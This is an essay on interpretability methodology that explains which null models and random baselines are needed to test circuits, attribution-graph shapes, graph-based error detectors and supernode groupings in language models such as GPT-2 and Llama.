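A claim about a circuit is more specific than a claim about a hub or a module. It specifies which components carry out a behaviour, and researchers can test part of it by changing those components and rerunning the model. Circuits still need baselines because a large network has so many possible subsets of components that a search will often find one that seems to work. Attribution graphs also need baselines because pruning can create the shape that researchers then interpret.

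### Finding a circuit

GPT-2 small, an early language model, tends to complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. A search for the circuit behind this behaviour might go as follows:

1. Make each attention head and each feedforward layer a node, and draw an edge wherever one node's output feeds into another.
2. Write a corrupted version of each prompt, for example with 1901 in place of 1973, so that almost any later year would fit.
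3. Estimate how much the model's loss changes if an edge carries its value from the corrupted prompt.
4. Keep the edges with the largest estimates.
5. Run the model on the original prompts with every other edge carrying its corrupted value, and compare the output with the full model's.

If the outputs match closely, the circuit is faithful. Testing every edge separately at step 3 would take one run per edge, so many researchers use an approximation:

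importance of edge e ≈ |(e_original − e_corrupted) · ∂L/∂e|,

where L is the loss. A single backward pass through the model gives the gradient ∂L/∂e for all edges at once.

### Pruning an attribution graph

To build an attribution graph, Ameisen and colleagues replace the feedforward layers with transcoders, which approximate the same outputs using a few active features, and hold the attention pattern fixed. The effect of one feature on another is then linear, so a program can calculate each edge directly.

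The full graph is too large to read. A common way to prune it is to rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the highest until they account for a chosen share of the total. This threshold has side effects like those of thresholds on correlations. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) kept 40% of the influence and got 42 features. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) used a threshold of 95% and got 1,182 features for the same prompt and model, though with a different kind of transcoder.

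Suppose that in a small graph, one feature, H, carries two thirds of a prompt's effect on the answer in a single step. The other third travels through 20 separate chains of two features each.

| Share of node influence kept | Features | Longest path | Share of the remaining effect that passes through H | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 edges | 100% | 0.33 |
| 80% | 25 | 3 edges | 77% | 0.054 |
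| 100% | 41 | 3 edges | 67% | 0.034 |

In the full graph, a third of the effect bypasses H, but at 50%, H looks like a bottleneck and the model seems to reason in one step.

The same setting can also produce graphs of very different sizes. If ten features carry 80% of the influence for one answer and 500 do for another, the pruned graphs will have ten and 500 features, and this difference in size alone may make their path lengths and densities differ. An absolute cut-off could instead remove most of the graph for an answer that depends on many small contributions. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a cut-off, keeping each neuron whose attribution exceeds 0.5% of the output score.

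The size of a simplified graph also affects its completeness score. For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo's automatic method grouped 458 features, which carried 53% of the influence from input to output. A human annotator's version had 21 features and scored 30%. The larger graph would probably score higher however the method chose its features, and scoring a random set of 458 features would show how much of the difference comes from size.

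### What each baseline tests

| Baseline | What it keeps | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Empty circuit | The rule for replacing edges | The circuit's edges contribute something |
| Random subgraph of equal size | The number of edges | The choice of edges matters |
| Random subgraph with the same layers and degrees | Also each node's number of edges and the number of edges between each pair of layers | The particular connections matter, beyond which components the circuit uses |
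| Same search in an untrained model | The architecture and the search | Training makes a difference to the circuits the search can find |
| Same search with shuffled labels | The model, the prompts and the search | The search finds more than it could fit by chance |
| Random groups of features | The number of features in each group and, ideally, their layers | The features in a group share a role |

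Random subgraphs of equal size are easy to beat. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges, and every circuit beats all 100. But a random set may not connect the input to the output. In a graph of 150 components, each joined to every later one, a random 1% of the edges contains an average of 0.04 complete routes from input to output, so more than 95% of such sets contain none.

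A fairer comparison starts from the circuit and swaps edges that run between the same pair of layers, which leaves every component's degree unchanged. If the swapped versions are just as faithful, the analysis has identified important components but not the connections between them.

A circuit search in an untrained model needs the empty circuit as a reference, because an untrained block adds little to the residual stream and a very small circuit may already reproduce the model's output. The useful comparison is how much each circuit improves on the empty one.

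Running a circuit search on shuffled labels shows how easily the search can fit noise. Suppose a task has two possible answers and a researcher scores circuits on ten prompts. A circuit that answers at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels, so a search through 100,000 unrelated circuits would find about 98 with perfect scores. On new prompts, each would be right only about half the time.

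*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) recommends testing circuits at a fixed series of sizes, and uses ten, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, plus the empty circuit. It also recommends scoring circuits separately on the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong. When the model is wrong, a faithful circuit should give the same incorrect answer. A circuit that gives the correct answer may do the task well, but it does not explain what the model did.

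### Which known circuits passed

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a circuit into formal tests and applied them to six published examples. Two were in small networks that researchers had built by hand to run known programs. The others came from trained transformers. Three tests describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to do better on a random prompt.
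- Independence: after removing the circuit, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: every edge matters more than an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-built circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated pattern) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (predicting the next variable name in code documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
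| Indirect object (working out who received something) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (the example with years) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

In all three tests the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a pass means only that the test found no violation. A test with too few prompts could pass a poor circuit, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests would do so. Failures are therefore more informative than passes. For example, Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit without making it less faithful.

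A more lenient test compared each circuit with 100 random circuits. The team built these from complete paths between input and output to avoid disconnected edges. To pass, a circuit had to be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits beat random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the other two beat random circuits containing 30%.

A circuit can beat a random circuit that is nearly the whole model whenever the behaviour depends on many specific edges. If a behaviour needed 30 particular edges and a random circuit kept each edge with a probability of 90%, it would keep all 30 only 4% of the time. The result is good evidence that these circuits are not arbitrary, but it does not show that they are complete or that no other circuit would work.

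Removing a circuit was a less reliable test. For all four circuits from trained transformers, removing the circuit did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. But when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, removing the docstring circuit no longer did clearly more damage. For the indirect-object and greater-than circuits, giving every edge in the model its corrupted value did less damage than corrupting the circuit alone, possibly because corrupting only the circuit makes the model process a mix of two sentences instead of one consistent sentence. The effect disappeared when the team set the removed values to zero.

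### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Méloux and colleagues (2025), who searched toy networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, including in random networks. They also found that minor experimental choices changed which circuit a search discovered.

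Redundancy is one reason that faithful circuits can differ between searches and fail the independence test. Suppose a behaviour takes five steps, and each step has its own pair of interchangeable attention heads. Choosing one head per step gives 2⁵ = 32 minimal circuits, all perfectly faithful. Two searches that each pick a circuit at random would share half their heads on average. Removing either circuit would leave five heads that can still do the whole task, so both circuits would fail the independence test.

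The two searches would therefore disagree even with unlimited data. Repeating a search on resampled prompts, with different replacement values and random seeds, shows which edges appear every time. An edge that appears in half the runs might be noise or one of two working alternatives. A researcher can tell which by disabling one alternative and checking whether the model switches to the other.

The features in an attribution graph have a similar weakness. Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders get similar interpretability scores on random and trained transformers. Birardi and Paulo note that standard reconstruction measures can be similar too. A likely reason is that random layers still give different words different activations. A feature that responds only to the word "Texas" is easy to describe, and the description predicts its activity well, whether or not the model has learned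 anything about Texas.

This does not make trained features meaningless, since trained models scored clearly higher than untrained ones in *The Signs Were Always There*. Birardi and Paulo argue that the measure is at fault, and score features by their effect on the model's output instead. By the same argument, plausible labels on an attribution graph are little evidence that the graph describes a learned computation.

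### Judging a model's reasoning by the shape of its graph

Attribution graphs might still be useful for catching mistakes. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tested this on chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They replaced the feedforward layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and built a graph at the end of each step. They pruned each graph, typically keeping 80% of the influence, and summarized it with node counts, activation strengths, density, path lengths and similar numbers. They then trained a classifier on these numbers to tell wrong steps from correct ones.

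The AUROC values below are the probability, in per cent, that a wrong step gets a higher error score than a correct one, with chance at 50.

| Task | Wrong steps in the data | Graph classifier | Best alternative | Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.5 | 76.5 | 37% |
| True-or-false logic | 0.2% | 75.9 | 58.8 | 79% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 6.6% | 70.2 | 62.6 | 80% |

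Even the arithmetic classifier would be hard to use as a monitor. If 120 of 10,000 steps were errors, it would catch 114 of them but also flag about 3,665 correct steps. The logic score is imprecise because the test set has only about 50 errors.

The graph classifier scored well above the best alternative on every task, and that alternative was always a measure of output confidence. The comparison is a little uneven because the classifier was trained on labelled steps and the confidence measures were not. The classifier's inputs also include two measures of confidence.

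Zhao and colleagues did not report how well graph size or text length alone predicts errors, though either plausibly could. Llama's accuracy on the arithmetic problems falls from 94.8% with three operators to 52.8% with ten, and problems with more operators are longer. One of the classifier's inputs is the total number of active features. Each of the 32 transcoders allows at most 128 active features per token, so each token contributes at most 4,096, and the total may depend almost entirely on the number of tokens.

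Length probably doesn't explain all of the graph classifier's advantage, since the advantage held among arithmetic problems with the same number of operators. But a step's position in the solution could still matter. On GSM8K, a graph built before the model wrote a step predicted the step's correctness as well (70.3) as one built afterwards (70.2), so much of the signal may come from how hard the step is rather than from traces of a faulty calculation. On arithmetic, the later graph was clearly better (92.5 against 86.0).

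The graph's topology added little to the other measurements. Leaving out all topological features lowered the arithmetic score from 92.5 to 90.9, while leaving out activations and influence lowered it to 88.3. This kind of test can understate the importance of features that overlap, so scores for topology alone and size alone would be more informative.

The team also plotted the graphs and found a region containing only correct steps. GSM8K has 14 correct steps for every wrong one, so some regions would contain only correct steps even if the labels were random. Shuffling the labels many times would show how large a region to expect by chance.

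*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to lines of code, reaching AUROCs of 79.9 for Python, 72.2 for C++ and 68.1 for Java. The alternatives scored at most 59. But the number of active features differed between correct and incorrect lines by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.498). If this number followed a bell curve in both groups, the count alone would give an AUROC of about 64, better than every alternative. Performance rose to nearly 92 on longer programs, which is encouraging but also makes a baseline that uses line number and program length more important.

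Classifiers transferred poorly in both projects. A classifier trained on GSM8K scored 46 on logic, below chance, and one trained on C++ scored 53 on Python. If wrong reasoning has a characteristic graph shape, these measurements do not capture one that holds across tasks.

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions using retrieved documents. They compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers for each of three datasets, using graphs whose nodes were tokens. The graphs for correct answers had longer paths, higher average degree and density, and influence that was less concentrated on one node.

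Several of these measures depend on the numbers of nodes and edges. A longer answer adds nodes, which allows longer paths and tends to lower the largest node's share of influence. Average degree is fixed by the number of nodes and the density:

average degree = 2 × (number of nodes − 1) × density.

The share of three-node groups with no edges, another of their measures, also falls as density rises. Size alone does not fully explain the results, because larger graphs tend to be less dense and the graphs of correct answers were denser. A comparison with random graphs that have the same numbers of nodes and edges, and whose edges run only forwards through the text, would show whether any difference in shape remains.

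The trained detector was on average 11.53% more accurate than asking the model whether its own answer was correct. Self-judgement is a weak baseline for a detector trained on labelled answers. A better baseline would be a classifier given the model's confidence and the lengths of the question, documents and answer.

Other results are less promising. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds only slight differences in graph structure between 100 hallucinated and 50 correct answers about images. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examines 57 failures, 23 of them with detailed attribution graphs, and finds no single structural measure that separates them into clear types.

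To credit a detector's accuracy to graph shape, a researcher could train it in three stages:

1. Use only the number of tokens, the position of the step, the numbers of nodes and edges, and output confidence.
2. Add the activations and layers of the features, but not their connections.
3. Add the connections, then repeat the training with edges swapped between the same pairs of layers.

If the detector works equally well with the swapped graphs, it is not using the particular pattern of connections. All the steps from one solution should go in the same set, either training or test. This comparison doesn't require an untrained copy of the model, which would need its own transcoders. Zhao and colleagues trained their transcoders on 32 high-end processors.

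Until someone runs this comparison, the reported accuracies are good evidence that measurements from inside a model can help predict its errors, but only weak evidence that the graph's shape can.

### Random groups as a control for supernodes

Even a pruned attribution graph usually has too many features to read one by one, so researchers combine related features into supernodes. Three recent projects automate this step, with different controls.

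Patel and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of the features and asked it to group them. A second test measured whether a group's description was good enough to pick out one of its features from among ten.

| Grouping | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% |
| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 80.8% |
| Human | 66.6% |
| Random | 22.1% |
| Guessing | 10% |

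The groups are clearly more coherent than random ones. Random groups still score above chance, probably because each group's description was based on those of its members. This overlap may also favour automatic groups over human ones, since the automatic method sorted features by the same descriptions the test uses. The incorrect options came from ungrouped features. When the method was given every feature, these were often ones it had excluded as irrelevant. That would make the test easier and could explain part of the rise to 93.4%.

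Patel and colleagues also asked 100 questions that require an intermediate fact, such as the state that contains Dallas. Their method found a supernode for that fact in 97 of them. However, the language model that formed the supernodes was given the question and could probably answer it without the graph. A useful control would be to give the model the same question with features from another prompt's graph, and count how often it still forms a supernode for the intermediate fact, such as "Texas".

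Arora and colleagues group neurons by their profiles, which record the input tokens that activate each neuron and the outputs it promotes. They compare several clustering methods using the silhouette score, which is near 1 for well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. Their preferred method scored 0.07 with 16 clusters and 0.19 with 64. These scores are low, and running the same method on shuffled profiles would show whether they are higher than the scores it gets on noise. This matters for safety because Arora and colleagues used the groups to look for the cause of a jailbreak that made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give harmful medical advice.

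Birardi and Paulo used the most demanding controls. They suppressed the features for one entity, such as Indiana, amplified those for another, such as Minnesota, and checked whether the model's answer changed from Indianapolis to Saint Paul. They repeated this test for each pair with the same number of random features from the same layers. In each percentage they report, a pair counts as a success if at least one of several attempts worked.

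| Questions about | Pairs | Supernodes | Matched random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Random features might fail merely because they have little influence, so the researchers also tried the most influential features in the graph, matching their total influence to that of the supernodes. These worked for only 4.2% of the pairs of states and 4.4% of the pairs of books. This is strong evidence that the supernodes contain the right features for the task, though a simpler method might find them too. Choosing features that respond to the target's name, without using the graph, would test whether the graph is necessary.

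In three of the four domains, intervening on matched random features made the original answer less likely by a larger margin than intervening on the supernodes did. A drop in the original answer's probability is therefore poor evidence on its own that a group has a particular role. Patel and colleagues found that suppressing the supernode for the intermediate fact made the correct answer less likely and amplifying it made the answer more likely. The amplification result is better evidence, since disrupting almost any part of a computation can make a correct answer less likely.

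### When an intervention is enough

A researcher can directly test the claim that a feature contributes to an answer by changing the feature and checking whether the answer changes. This claim does not need a null model for the graph's shape. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program for building attribution graphs, lets users set features to any value and rerun the model.

Llama made a mistake in 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) by multiplying 7 by 14 before adding the last 7. When Zhao and colleagues set a feature associated with multiplication to zero, the model did the addition first and reached the correct answer, 147. This result would hold even if the same feature were equally central in a randomized graph.

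An intervention still needs its own comparisons. Zeroing other features from the same layer with similar activations would show whether this feature was special. Trying the change on many problems would show whether it corrects a type of error or only worked once by chance. The strength of the change also matters. Birardi and Paulo first amplified features by a factor of 20, but most of their successful swaps needed a factor near 2.4 or 6.9.

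A successful intervention does not validate every claim about the graph that suggested it. The multiplication experiment supports a claim about one feature, but it does not show that errors have a distinctive density or path length. Guo and colleagues raised accuracy from 56.5% to 61.6% on 667 questions by increasing attention to the question and reducing early attention to the retrieved documents. This supports their claim that the model sometimes relies too little on the question, but not the claim that longer paths make answers more accurate.

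| Claim | Direct test | Comparison still needed |
|---|---|---|
| This feature contributes to the answer | Change the feature | Similar features from the same layer |
| These edges are enough for the behaviour | Run them alone on new prompts | Empty and random circuits of equal size |
| This node is a bottleneck | Block the node and check whether the effect gets through another way | Blocking other nodes with similar activations |
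| The circuit is unusually modular | None | Subgraphs with the same layers and degrees |
| Wrong answers have shallower graphs | None | Graphs matched for size, text length and confidence |

A causal version of the last claim could be tested with short chains of computation as the null. If longer chains help a model answer correctly, blocking some of them should reduce its accuracy more than blocking short chains that carry the same total influence.
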